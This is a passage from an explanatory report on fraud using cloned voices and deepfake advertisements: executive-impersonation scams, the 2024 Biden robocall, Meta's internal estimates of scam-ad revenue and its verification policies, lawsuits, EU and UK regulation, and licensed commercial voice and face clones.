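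Most of the attempts must have failed. The indictment lists losses for six victims, ranging from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. These losses total $31.9 million, an average of $5.3 million each. If the other victims lost similar amounts, about 24 companies paid. The group allegedly targeted thousands, so the success rate was little more than 1% even if "thousands" means only 2,000. In one failed attempt in October 2024, an employee of a New York investment firm authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment, according to *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026).

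Fraudsters obtained payments of this size before they could clone voices. The Algemeiner's *Fake CEO Scammers Indicted in Israel* (2016) reports that four people allegedly took about $10 million from five European companies with fake email accounts and forged documents. By posing as a Chanel employee, they got a perfume retailer to transfer almost $6.2 million, more than the average loss of the six companies in the New York indictment. Fox News' *Israel says con men stole millions from global companies* reports that defendants in Israel also telephoned companies and introduced themselves as senior executives. Impersonation without a clone works best on employees who have never spoken to the executive, but a cloned voice can also fool those who have. Executives' voices are easy to clone because they speak at conferences and on calls with investors.

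According to *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* (Cole, 2026), fraudsters cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner in February 2026, and a private bank transferred $108 million, almost as much as in the whole New York case. Cole mentions the fraud only in passing and gives no evidence that the voice was cloned.

### Officials

Cole describes a scam voicemail that a resident of Osceola County, Florida, received in October 2026. Callers in such scams typically claim that the victim has missed jury duty or faces an arrest warrant, and demand payment. Sheriff Chris Blackmon said the fraudsters had cloned the voice of a man called Steve Moser and used his picture.

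Cole describes Moser as the sheriff, apparently by mistake, since Blackmon holds that post. Cole's source, a local News6 report, seems to identify Moser as a captain, while *AI scammers clone deputies’ voices to demand money from Osceola County residents* (Lindsay, 2026) refers to "a real deputy". Blackmon's statement is the evidence that the voice was cloned. He is better placed than most victims to judge because he knows his colleague's voice, and a voicemail can be replayed and tested. The reports mention neither a test nor a payment by the resident.

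The same scam works without a cloned voice. In August 2026, callers posing as a real deputy demanded money from residents of Ozaukee County, Wisconsin, over missed jury duty. Zimmermann (2026) joked in *Ozaukee County Sheriff Being Spoofed in Scam Attempts* that the deputy's "voice hasn't changed", which suggests that the callers sounded nothing like him. Most residents have never heard their local deputies speak, so a clone helps mainly with people who know the deputy or who look up a video of him before they pay.

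An official's voice is more useful against people who work with that official. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior US officials since April, and in December it said that the activity went back to 2023. The impostors sent text messages and AI-generated voice messages, mostly to current and former officials and their contacts. After some friendly exchanges, they asked the recipient to move to another messaging service and sent a link that could give them access to the recipient's accounts. Someone who takes over an official's account can write to all the official's contacts under a trusted name.

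The FBI's warning covers a whole campaign, but it includes no recordings and doesn't explain how investigators recognised the clones. A State Department cable from July 2025 gave more detail about one impostor, who used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal, and left voicemails for at least two of them. One American official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were "not very sophisticated".

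Like the clips in the fake kidnapping, voice messages suit this kind of fraud because the sender can prepare them in advance and does not have to answer questions. They are also plausible, since a busy minister might well leave a short message and ask for a reply in writing.

### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received a recorded call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It began with one of his favourite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and urged Democrats to save their votes for the general election in November, although voting in the primary would not have stopped anyone from voting then. The state's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls were made. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was running a campaign in support of Biden.

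Steve Kramer, a political consultant, organized the calls. He had worked for Dean Phillips, a congressman who was challenging Biden for the nomination, but Phillips's campaign condemned the calls and said it had known nothing about them. Kramer paid Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, $150 to make the recording, and sent him a script. Carpenter told NBC News in February 2024 that he had cloned Biden's voice with ElevenLabs in less than 20 minutes, for a dollar, and that he had not known how Kramer would use it.

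Kramer admitted his part within days of Carpenter's interview. He said he had spent $500 in all and received about $5 million worth of attention. The $500 works out to between 2 and 10 cents a call. He said he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI.

These calls have the strongest evidence of a clone of any described here. Voters saved recordings, the security firm Pindrop analysed one and identified ElevenLabs as the likely source, ElevenLabs suspended an account, and both men confessed. Biden could also say at once that he had never recorded the message, an advantage investigators lack in family cases. The calls were election interference rather than theft, because they did not seek money.

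The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. It based the fine on the false caller ID, not the cloned voice. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million. American carriers attach a digital signature to each call, with a rating of how sure they are that the caller has a right to use the number displayed. Lingo had given Kramer's calls the highest rating without checking.

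New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, who stood trial in June 2025 on 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. Each felony carried up to seven years in prison. Kramer did not deny arranging the calls. His lawyers argued that there had been no real election to suppress, because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise the January primary, which the state held earlier than party rules allowed. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never included Biden's name and Biden had not entered the primary.

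The jury acquitted Kramer on every charge. The verdict did not depend on doubt about the clone, and it left the FCC's fine in place. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay it. To collect an unpaid fine, the FCC has to rely on the Justice Department to sue.

### US law on AI voices in calls

The FCC responded to the Biden calls within 18 days. On 8 February 2024 it ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices, including clones, count as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice".

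The ruling, though often called a ban, only requires callers to have the recipient's consent before using an artificial voice in a call to a mobile phone. Emergency calls are exempt. A shop may therefore use an actor's cloned voice to ring customers who have agreed to such calls. Political campaigns and other noncommercial callers may also make up to three artificial-voice calls to a home landline in 30 days without consent.

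People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. For 5,000 calls, the lowest estimate of the number made in New Hampshire, that would come to at least $2.5 million. State attorneys general can also sue. These penalties may deter a company or consultant who can be identified and has money to pay, but they do little to deter an anonymous caller abroad.

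The law probably covers a fraudster who plays a cloned clip to a victim's mobile phone, even if he dials by hand, because it restricts artificial voices as well as automatic dialling. It is less clear whether someone speaking live through voice conversion software is using an "artificial" voice.

The FCC's interpretation has also carried less weight since June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal trial judges do not have to follow the commission's reading of the 1991 act. A judge could now decide that a cloned voice is not an artificial voice, though the ordinary meaning of "artificial" supports the FCC's reading. In August 2024 the commission proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI at the start of a call, but it did not adopt the rule before the change of administration in January 2025.

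Prosecutors can use existing laws against callers who steal money with a cloned voice. The New York indictment charges the three men with wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, whether or not the voice is cloned. These laws also cover the Martinez call, where the difficulty is finding the caller.

Some members of Congress want a law specifically against AI impersonation. Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* (2026) describes the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which Senators Tim Sheehy, a Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat, introduced in early 2026. The bill would amend the main federal communications law to create a national framework against "digital impersonation fraud". In April 2026 it was still with the Senate's commerce committee. Senator Maggie Hassan has also asked cloning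 companies whether they have moved beyond self-attestation.

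## How do fraudulent deepfake advertisements work, and why do platforms carry them?

A fraudulent advertisement uses a deepfake of a well-known person to draw viewers to a chat group or website, where fraudsters persuade them to pay. Platforms carry these advertisements because they sell space to almost anyone within minutes, leave most of the checking to software and would lose revenue if they turned more advertisers away. Most of the evidence concerns Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, because Reuters obtained its internal documents.

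### One advertisement, from face to payment

*Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes an advertisement on Meta's platforms that appeared to show Savita Subramanian, Bank of America's head of US equity and quantitative strategy, promoting a free "trading training" group. The group claimed "95% accuracy" and returns of 30% to 40% a day. Investors who fell for the scheme sued Meta in *Bouck v. Meta*. They had clicked on advertisements featuring Subramanian, Kevin O'Leary of the television show *Shark Tank* and similar figures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026).

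Market strategists often speak on television and at conferences, so fraudsters can easily find footage of them and may not need to clone a voice. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Tushnet and Goldman, 2026) doesn't mention a cloned voice in the Subramanian advertisement. The evidence that AI played a part is the investors' allegation that the fraudsters used Meta's software to produce variations of the advertisement. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that other fraudsters used AI-generated videos of the investment strategist Abby Joseph Cohen to lure people from Instagram advertisements into WhatsApp groups.

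The fraudsters next need an advertising account. To buy most advertisements from Meta, a customer needs only a user account, which requires an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth. If Meta bans the advertiser, the same person can sign up again. Reuters reported these details in a series of investigations, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

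Meta's software can then help improve the advertisement. The investors in *Bouck* pointed to three tools. Flexible Format chooses the advertisement's layout and where it appears. Dynamic Creative combines the advertiser's pictures, text and sound into different versions for different viewers. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new text, alter images and add buttons, such as a link to a WhatsApp group.

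An automated auction determines which advertisers get to show their advertisements, and Meta's targeting system predicts who is likely to respond. The investors alleged that Meta's tools had shown them celebrities and investors of their own race or national origin, and that this made them more likely to click.

The advertisement leads to a chat group, where supposed advisers recommend a cheap, thinly traded share that the organisers already own in large numbers. Suppose the organisers bought a million shares at $1 each, the group's purchases push the price up, and they sell at an average of $4. They make $3 million, the price collapses and the members are left with the loss. The victims buy real shares, possibly through their own brokers, so a bank has little reason to stop the payment.

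This kind of fraud, called a pump-and-dump scheme, can bring in a lot of money. In March 2025, federal prosecutors in Illinois announced that the FBI had seized $214 million from the promoters of a scheme that also started with Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Reuters reports that the prosecutors charged seven people from Taiwan and Malaysia, who were still at large.

In other investment frauds, the victim pays the fraudsters directly. People who click on the advertisements usually reach a fraudulent web page that may ask for their payment details, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Starmer advertisements worked this way.

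Health products take less persuasion to sell, because the viewer can buy a pill or cream straight from the page. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) describes posts that promote medical products with invented testimonials from celebrities or supposed doctors, some of whom urge viewers to give up their prescribed treatment. Fraudsters often use deepfake videos for these endorsements. Shoppers in Taiwan were among those who bought bogus health supplements from advertisements on Meta's platforms. Buyers probably lose less money than investors, but a patient who stops taking heart medicine on a fake cardiologist's advice could die.

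### A reporter's test

In November 2025 Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, tested Meta's checks with advertisements in which he asked people if they wanted to earn 10% a week, which is more than 14,000% a year if compounded. He bought the space through agencies and told them he intended to break Meta's rules.

Advantage+ suggested ten variations, some with AI-generated people of different ethnicities. One began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised a steady weekly income from a "proven system". Horwitz had written neither phrase. Meta's system prompted him to approve all ten so that it could spend his money on the most successful, but he declined because some of the claims were false.

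The first advertisements went live within 20 minutes. They reached more than 20,000 people and drew over three dozen enquiries. Horwitz told everyone who enquired that he was a reporter. At his planned budget of about $300, each enquiry cost roughly $8. A fraudster who took $1,000 from one in every hundred people who enquired would earn an average of $10 per enquiry, more than the advertising cost.

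The test probably makes Meta's ordinary checks look weaker than they are. Horwitz used accounts belonging to large Chinese agencies, and Meta has a person review a suspect advertisement from such an account before removing it. When he tried without an agency, Meta's software shut the advertisements down. He also did not impersonate anyone, so the test could not show whether Meta would have recognised a deepfake of a celebrity.

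With the agencies' protection, an advertisement keeps running until someone reviews it, which can take days. One Meta document acknowledges that this gives scammers enough time to reach a huge audience. After Reuters contacted Meta about the test, the company deleted its public directory of partner agencies and began reviewing the programme.

### Meta's internal estimates

On 6 November 2025 Reuters published the first of its articles on Meta's internal documents. According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that 10.1% of its revenue for the year, about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning those with clear signs of fraud.

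The 15 billion figure counts each time an advertisement appears on a screen, so a single advertisement can account for millions. Meta's apps had about 3.5 billion daily users in mid-2025, according to *The Scam Ad Machine* (Corrons, Karabeyli and colleagues, 2026). That is about four appearances per user per day.

There are four estimates of Meta's revenue from these advertisements. The Media Leader, a trade publication, attributes the last to a Meta executive called Amin.

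| Estimate for 2024 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $16 billion | Scams, illegal gambling, banned medical products and other prohibited advertising |
| $7 billion a year | Advertisements with clear signs of fraud |
| $3.5 billion every six months | Scam advertisements with "higher legal risk", such as those that falsely claim to represent a brand or public figure |
| $5 billion to $7 billion (3% to 4% of revenue) | "Real scams", according to Amin |

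The second and third estimates come to the same amount over a year, so they may describe the same advertisements.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He also said the documents gave a selective view, but declined to provide a corrected figure. Amin's later estimate supports his objection to the $16 billion figure, but it also puts Meta's income from scams close to the internal figure of $7 billion, so the lower number is safer to use for fraud.

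Stone also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. The fall in reports is weak evidence of a fall in fraud. Jonathan Bellack, a former Google employee, argued that people may stop reporting if it is a nuisance and nothing happens, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Users had some reason to stop, since Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters who had messaged users.

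### Removal at 95% certainty

Meta's software estimates the probability that each advertiser is a fraudster, and the company bans an advertiser on this basis only if the probability is at least 95%. If the software gives each of 1,000 advertisers a 90% probability and is right on average, 900 of them are fraudsters, but Meta bans none of them on this basis.

A high threshold protects honest businesses. If Meta banned all 1,000 advertisers, it would ban 100 honest ones, some of which might depend on Facebook for customers. But a 95% threshold implies that banning one honest advertiser is about as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in business, and users who have lost their savings to fraud might disagree.

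Meta was also slow to act on repeated violations. It blocked small advertisers only after they had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, and some large customers could collect more than 500 flags without losing their accounts. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this figure was a projection rather than a firm limit.

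Meta's business in China is the clearest sign that the company could have done more. In 2024 about 19% of its advertising revenue from Chinese customers came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

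### How the auction penalty works

Under a policy it calls "penalty bids", Meta charges advertisers more if it suspects them of fraud but they fall below its threshold for removal. The following example assumes a simple auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the runner-up's bid, and a made-up penalty that halves every suspect's bid.

Four suspected fraudsters each compete with a different honest shop for 1,000 views. Each shop bids $10, three of the suspects bid $12 and the fourth bids $24. Without a penalty, all four suspects win and pay $10 each, so Meta earns $40 and shows four suspect advertisements.

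With the penalty, the three bids of $12 count as $6. The shops win those auctions and pay $6 each. The bid of $24 counts as $12, which still beats the shop's $10. To match the shop after the penalty, the fourth suspect has to pay $20:

revenue with the penalty = 3 × $6 + $20 = $38

In this example, Meta now shows one suspect advertisement instead of four and loses only $2. The real results seem to have been similar in kind. According to the documents, higher prices make up for some of the lost sales, and Stone said that scam reports fell in tests and revenue dropped slightly.

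The penalty reduces fraud, but the suspects who can afford to pay the most keep advertising. A fraudster who expects to take $50,000 from each victim can outbid one who sells fake face cream, so the policy is least effective against the frauds that do the most damage to each victim. Meta also earns more from each advertisement that gets through, which is hard to defend if the company believes that the advertiser is probably a criminal.

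### How many are deepfakes?

All of Meta's estimates cover scam advertisements whether or not they contain a deepfake. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the share that do. Deepfakes of public figures fit Meta's "higher legal risk" category, but so do fake shops that use a famous brand's logo.

The Tech Transparency Project, an American research group, has come closest to counting deepfake advertisements. It found 63 scam advertisers that had spent $49 million on more than 150,000 political advertisements on Meta's platforms, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2025). The scammers used deepfakes of politicians such as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders to promote nonexistent government benefits. They spent an average of about $327 per advertisement, roughly three times the maximum for the Starmer campaign.

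The $49 million equals 0.7% of the $7 billion a year that Meta earned from "higher risk" advertisements. This percentage is not an estimate of the deepfake share, because some of the 150,000 advertisements may have contained no deepfake, the spending may have spread over several years, and the count excludes investment and health frauds.

Larger studies measure fraud but do not count deepfakes separately. Corrons and colleagues, who work for the security company Gen, collected 14.6 million English-language advertisements shown on Meta's platforms in the EU and Britain over 23 days. They found that 31% led to scams, phishing pages or malicious software. Ten advertisers were responsible for 56% of these.

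The 31% figure overstates how often users see scam advertisements. These advertisements received 304 million of the 10.76 billion views in the sample, or 2.8%. Each received about 67 views on average, compared with more than 1,000 for each of the others, perhaps because fraudsters spread small budgets over many versions or because Meta removes the advertisements early. The company behind the report sells protection against online fraud, so it has an interest in large numbers, though the report includes the data needed to calculate the 2.8% share.

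In *A year in scams*, Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) lists scams involving celebrities and public figures first among the trends it saw in 2025. The ASA says these scams increasingly use AI-generated images and deepfake videos, mostly to promote cryptocurrency and other investments. It received 2,589 reports of possible scams that year and sent 169 alerts to platforms. The reports came from people who knew where to complain, so they are a poor guide to how many deepfake advertisements there were.

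Counts that rely on searching for a celebrity's name, often in Meta's public Ad Library, may also be too low. According to the Reuters documents, Meta's staff worked out which names and keywords Japanese regulators were likely to search for, ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. They later did this in other countries. Stone replied that this was not misleading because the company also removed the advertisements from its platforms. That is true of each deleted advertisement, but fraud that used less famous faces would have been more likely to remain.

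### What advertiser verification costs

Advertiser verification makes it harder for a banned fraudster to come back under a new name. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had checked more than 90% of them. Meta estimated in internal documents that it could introduce the same requirement in any country in under six weeks.

Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion, according to Reuters. It also expected to lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking advertisers who did not pass, which would be up to $7.9 billion a year based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. It expected fines for scam advertisements to be no more than $1 billion, far less than the cost of verification.

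According to a strategy document from November 2024, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was the company's policy and called verification one measure among many, "not a silver bullet".

Meta has since extended its checks. Verified advertisers brought in 55% of its advertising revenue in 2024 and 70% in 2025. The company aims for 90% by the end of 2026, with the rest coming from businesses it considers low-risk, according to PPC Land's *Meta deploys AI and law enforcement to fight scams across Facebook WhatsApp* (2026). These are shares of revenue, unlike Google's 90%, which is a share of advertisers. A few large brands can account for much of the revenue, so Meta could reach its target without checking most of its small advertisers.

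The unverified 10% could also contain a lot of fraud. Meta's revenue passed $200 billion in 2025, and a tenth of that is more than the $16 billion it originally estimated for all prohibited advertising. The amount of fraud will depend largely on how well Meta identifies low-risk businesses.

Verification has limits even when every advertiser must go through it. Consultants whom Meta hired to study its Chinese business found that advertisers used AI to forge identity documents. Fraudsters also hack the accounts of real people and businesses. Checking who paid for an advertisement does not establish that the person in the video agreed to appear, so a company could give its true name and address and still run a deepfake of Subramanian.

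Meta has required American political advertisers to prove their identity since 2018, yet the Tech Transparency Project found 63 scam advertisers that had run advertisements Meta's records class as political. This is a warning about relying on identity checks, but it does not prove that the checks failed, because some of the advertisements may have run as ordinary ones before Meta classified them as political.

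Advertisers can also make incomplete public disclosures. *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*, a study by Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues of deepfake advertising in Canada's 2025 election, found that nearly 40% of the advertisers gave no location and none claimed to be in Canada. The network grew from about 40 Facebook pages to 83 in a week.

### Results in Taiwan and Singapore

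In 2023, Taiwan required platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. After Meta failed to satisfy regulators, Taiwan extended the rule to all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to comply before the deadline.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that investment scam advertisements fell by 96% and advertisements that impersonated people by 94%. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, where verification is compulsory, it immediately cut scam advertisements by at most 29%.

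Both results could be right. Meta measured the immediate effect of verification, while the ministry measured the change over about a year in which Taiwan also fined Meta, scanned its advertisements with AI and opened a website where people could report fraud. The ministry counted only two types of scam, and fraudsters may have switched to others. Verification alone probably achieved much less than 96%, but it may work better alongside large fines and quick removal.

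Meta's analysis of Taiwan found that unverified advertisers ran twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones, so verified advertisers still ran a good deal of it.

Some of the fraud moved abroad. Many advertisers target several countries at once, so when Meta blocked them in Taiwan, its system showed their advertisements more often elsewhere. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue, and according to one document, the harm moved too. Suppose a fraudster pays for 100,000 views spread evenly over Taiwan and four other places. If Meta blocks the advertisement in Taiwan and the same budget buys the same number of views elsewhere, each of the other four gets 25,000 views instead of 20,000, and the total is still 100,000.

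This gives regulators a reason to act together. It also means a fall in one country overstates what the rule would achieve if every country adopted it, because fraudsters would then have no easy country to turn to and would try harder to pass the checks.

### Google, TikTok and X

According to Meta's documents, its staff reviewed online communities where fraudsters discuss their work and concluded in April 2025 that "it is easier to advertise scams on Meta platforms than Google". The consultants who studied Chinese advertising said that TikTok was stricter than Meta and that Google required thorough identity checks. Both conclusions are more credible because Meta had little reason to want them.

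The best outside comparison is *Sponsored by Scammers* (2026), by BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations. It covers 893 advertisements for financial scams that consumer groups in 13 European countries reported between December 2025 and March 2026.

| Platform's response | Meta | TikTok | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed after the report | 146 (29%) | 79 (22%) | 18 (60%) |
| Removed before review | 51 (10%) | 134 (37%) | 0 |
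| Rejected the report | 216 (43%) | 74 (21%) | 7 (23%) |
| Ignored the report | 90 (18%) | 73 (20%) | 5 (17%) |
| **Reports** | **503** | **360** | **30** |

TikTok had the lowest rate of removal after a report, but it said that another 134 of the reported advertisements had already gone. Including these, 59% of the advertisements reported to TikTok disappeared, almost the same as Google's 60%. Meta's figure on the same basis is 39%. Google's figure is based on only 30 reports, so a few different decisions would have changed it noticeably.

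The groups chose which advertisements to report, and the test measured how platforms handled complaints, not how common fraud was on each platform. It did not include X, for which there is no comparable evidence.

In response to EU consumer complaints, Google said it blocks more than 99% of advertisements that break its rules before they run, according to Dawn's *Google, Meta, TikTok hit by EU consumer complaints*. Meta said it had removed over 159 million scam advertisements in the previous year, 92% of them before anyone reported them. TikTok described scams as an industry-wide problem. These percentages can cover only the advertisements that a company has recognised as fraudulent. If Meta removed 100 scam advertisements, 92 of them before anyone reported them, and missed another 100, it could still report 92%.

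Reporting large numbers of advertisements is also difficult. Under EU law, platforms must give priority to reports from organisations known as "trusted flaggers". Auer, from one such organisation, told Investigate Europe (*Investment scammers slip through cracks in EU Big Tech law*) that her organisation had quickly found tens of thousands of advertisements showing well-known people, including a clearly AI-generated video of the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius. Meta accepts 20 links per report, so reporting 20,000 advertisements would take 1,000 reports. Some of the advertisements run for only a few hours, but Meta often takes days to remove even a handful.

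### Lawsuits in the United States

Section 230 protects platforms from liability only for what users post. The investors in *Bouck* argued that Meta had lost that protection because its AI tools had helped to write the fraudulent advertisements.

On 24 March 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, allowed the claims of aiding and abetting fraud, negligence and unjust enrichment to proceed. A service loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal. Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the fraudsters had supplied the offending content. Seeborg ruled that the investors had plausibly alleged that Meta's software generated some of the false statements, citing the text it had offered Horwitz.

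To aid and abet a fraud, Meta also had to know about it. The judge accepted that a general awareness of scams on its platforms was not enough. But he considered the Subramanian advertisement so absurd that a jury could infer Meta knew it was fraudulent after reviewing it. Meta pointed out that software did the review. The judge found this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use the software.

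Goldman, who writes about internet law, criticised the judge for not addressing the difficult question of when a machine can be said to know something. Tushnet objected that the ruling treats a company with automated review worse than one with no review. She also argued that if an advertisement is obviously ridiculous, the investors will struggle to prove that they reasonably believed it.

On the same day, Judge Seeborg dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*. The plaintiffs in that case complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, not that its AI had written them. The judge held that Section 230 protected Meta because the fraudsters alone had decided to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and invent their endorsements. The two rulings thus treat showing people a fraudulent advertisement differently from helping to write it.

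The investors' victory in *Bouck* lasted less than three months. On 11 June 2026 the judge dismissed that case too, under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a federal law that bars many state-law class actions over false statements connected with buying shares. The investors had got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to make the false statements. But the act barred the suit if those statements led them to buy the shares, and otherwise Meta had not caused the loss. In July another judge dismissed two similar cases on the same ground.

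The dismissal attracted little notice. On the day of the ruling, *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* (Pape, 2026) still reported that the claims could go ahead.

The trial judge's March reasoning about AI tools and Section 230 may still help other victims. The law that ended *Bouck* concerns share purchases, so it would not block a lawsuit by someone who bought a fake medicine. But other judges do not have to follow the trial judge's reasoning, and the victim would have to show that Meta's software contributed to the false claims.

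Other plaintiffs are trying to avoid Section 230 by focusing on what Meta tells the public about safety. The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in Washington, DC, over scam advertisements and assurances it considers misleading. Meta asked the court in June 2026 to dismiss the case, arguing partly that Facebook's terms of service prevent the organisation from suing there (Winters, 2026, *Meta's Response to CFA's Lawsuit*). The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, citing the Reuters investigation and accusing the company of knowingly exposing users to fraud. Meta rejects the allegations.

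### Duties in the EU and Britain

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. To show that a platform has failed in this duty, a regulator does not have to prove that the company knew about a particular advertisement.

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had broken this law. It found that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had received billions of views in the EU. It said Meta had not properly assessed known tactics, including AI-generated or manipulated content in which public figures seem to have profited from an investment. It also criticised Meta's detection of fake accounts and its tools for reporting fraud. The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind the advertisements it carries, for example through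 verification, and to exchange warnings with banks.

ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. The company said that in the past year it had removed 159 million scam advertisements and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams, and that it already uses verification and AI tools that detect the misuse of celebrities' images. Meta can now examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

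The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be more than $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta expected universal verification to cost less than that, at $9.9 billion in spending and a year's lost revenue combined. But a fine that large is unlikely. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 and the online shop Temu €200 million in May 2026, both far below the limit, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 6% turnover fine as EU finds Instagram breach addictive design* (2026).

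In August 2026, Poland asked the European Commission to fine Meta €250 million, citing a 2024 test in which Meta left up 106 of 122 fraudulent advertisements that Poland's cybersecurity team had reported. *Poland Wants Brussels to Fine Meta €250m* (2026), published by DuckDuckGoose, a company that sells deepfake detection, calculates that Meta would earn this amount in less than a week if prohibited advertising brought in the $16 billion a year that Meta projected. At the lower estimate of $7 billion, it would take about 15 days.

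In *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* (2026), the consumer federation BEUC asks the European Commission to examine TikTok and Google as well as Meta.

Britain's Online Safety Act also places duties on platforms that carry fraudulent advertising, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. But the regulator, Ofcom, was not due to enforce these duties until 2027, according to Which?'s *UK's advertising watchdog reveals the biggest scam ad trends of 2024*.

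## How do companies and political campaigns use cloned voices and faces in advertising?

Companies pay celebrities for permission to copy their voices and faces, translate presenters' speech into other languages in the same voice, and use AI performers supplied by advertising platforms. American political campaigns make deepfakes of opponents without their consent. In the 2026 midterm elections, political advertisers spent $187 million promoting advertisements made at least partly with AI, but that total includes advertisements that don't imitate anyone.

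### Licensed celebrities and translated voices

A licensed clone lets a company make more versions of an advertisement than an actor has time to record. In 2021 Cadbury ran a campaign in India with the film star Shah Rukh Khan, who let the company copy his face and voice. Owners of small shops could generate a version in which he named their shop. At one minute each, recording 10,000 versions himself would have taken Khan about 167 hours.

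ElevenLabs opened a marketplace for famous voices in November 2025, and Michael Caine was among the actors who joined. Companies apply to use a voice, and the person or their estate decides whether to allow it. Matthew McConaughey, an investor in ElevenLabs, used a clone of his voice to produce a Spanish version of his newsletter.

Software can translate an advertisement by transcribing the speech, translating the text and reading it aloud in a clone of the speaker's voice. For a video, it also matches the speaker's lip movements to the new audio. At HeyGen's price of 81 cents a minute, ten translations of a 30-second advertisement would cost about $4. The speaker may be unable to check the translations, so an error could make them appear to make a false claim.

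Listeners may object to a cloned voice even when the speaker consents. In 2023 Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, sent residents recorded calls in which a clone of his voice spoke languages he doesn't know, including Mandarin and Yiddish. Critics said the calls misled people about which languages he could speak.

### AI performers and the cost of a shoot

TikTok added AI avatars to its advertising tools in June 2024. It filmed paid actors and licensed their likenesses so that any advertiser could give the avatars a script. A company can also have an avatar made of its own spokesperson. Actors who license their likenesses for shared avatars give up some control over what they appear to recommend, and the same face could advertise two competing products.

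During the NBA Finals in June 2025, the prediction market Kalshi, where people bet on future events, showed an advertisement with AI-generated performers instead of actors. PJ Accetturo, who made it, generated 300 to 400 clips to get 15 he could use. He said it cost about $2,000, 95% less than a conventional advertisement, which implies a conventional cost of about $40,000. Neither figure includes the television time. The comparison is his own estimate, and he sells this kind of work.

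### Performers' objections

Performers object to losing work and to companies using old recordings for purposes they never agreed to. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings through the freelance site Fiverr for $1,200 and $400. They say that the buyers promised to use the recordings only for research or internal tests, but that the cloning company Lovo later sold copies of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed their trademark claims and much of their copyright case, but let them pursue Lovo under New York's likeness and consumer protection laws.

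SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, accepts cloning when performers control it. In August 2024 it made an agreement with Narrativ, an online marketplace for voice clones in audio advertisements. Members set their own price, at or above the union minimum, and decide which advertisements may use their voice. The union is more hostile to invented performers, because it says developers train them on actors' work without permission or payment.

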